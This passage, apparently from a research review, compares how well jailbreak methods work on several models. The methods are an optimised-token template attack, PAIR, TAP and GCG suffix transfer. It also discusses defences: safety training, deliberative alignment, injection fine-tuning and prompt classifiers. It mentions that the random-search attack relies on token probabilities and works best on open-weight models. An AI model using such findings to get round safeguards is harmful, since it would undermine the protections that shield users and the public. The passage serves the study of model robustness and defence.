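In Xu and colleagues' tests, the template with optimised tokens succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on 5% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which are later models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still vulnerable to PAIR, which succeeded on 54.5% of requests. Providers may have trained the later models against the template attack, which is public and well known. A simpler possible explanation is that the attack's random search normally relies on token probabilities, which some APIs withhold. The same attack succeeded on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-V3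 and 95% to Qwen3-235B, both of which have public weights.

Providers' disclosures are usually too general to settle the question. Xu and colleagues list GPT-3.5's safety methods as undisclosed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they list guardrails and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash the same two methods plus data filtering and supervised fine-tuning. Their entry for o1-mini includes deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. None of these labels specifies which attacks the training covered. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that recent models resist attacks better because of a combination of reasoning about safety rules, large-scale testing by outside experts and several layers of defence.

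In a 2025 report on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection, Google DeepMind described fine-tuning the model on injections generated by automated attacks. Its test attacks included a version of TAP. In the same year, Anthropic began using classifiers to screen prompts and replies on its most capable Claude models, mainly for requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. These measures came too late to affect the results from 2023 and 2024. They also address attacks in ordinary language, so they could narrow the gap by making PAIR and TAP less effective.

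Suffixes can fail to transfer even when the provider had no chance to patch its model against them. Meta released Llama 2 before GCG became public, yet the model resisted every suffix and prompt transferred from Vicuna in TAP's experiments. This suggests that strong general safety training can stop both kinds of transfer without any training on GCG.
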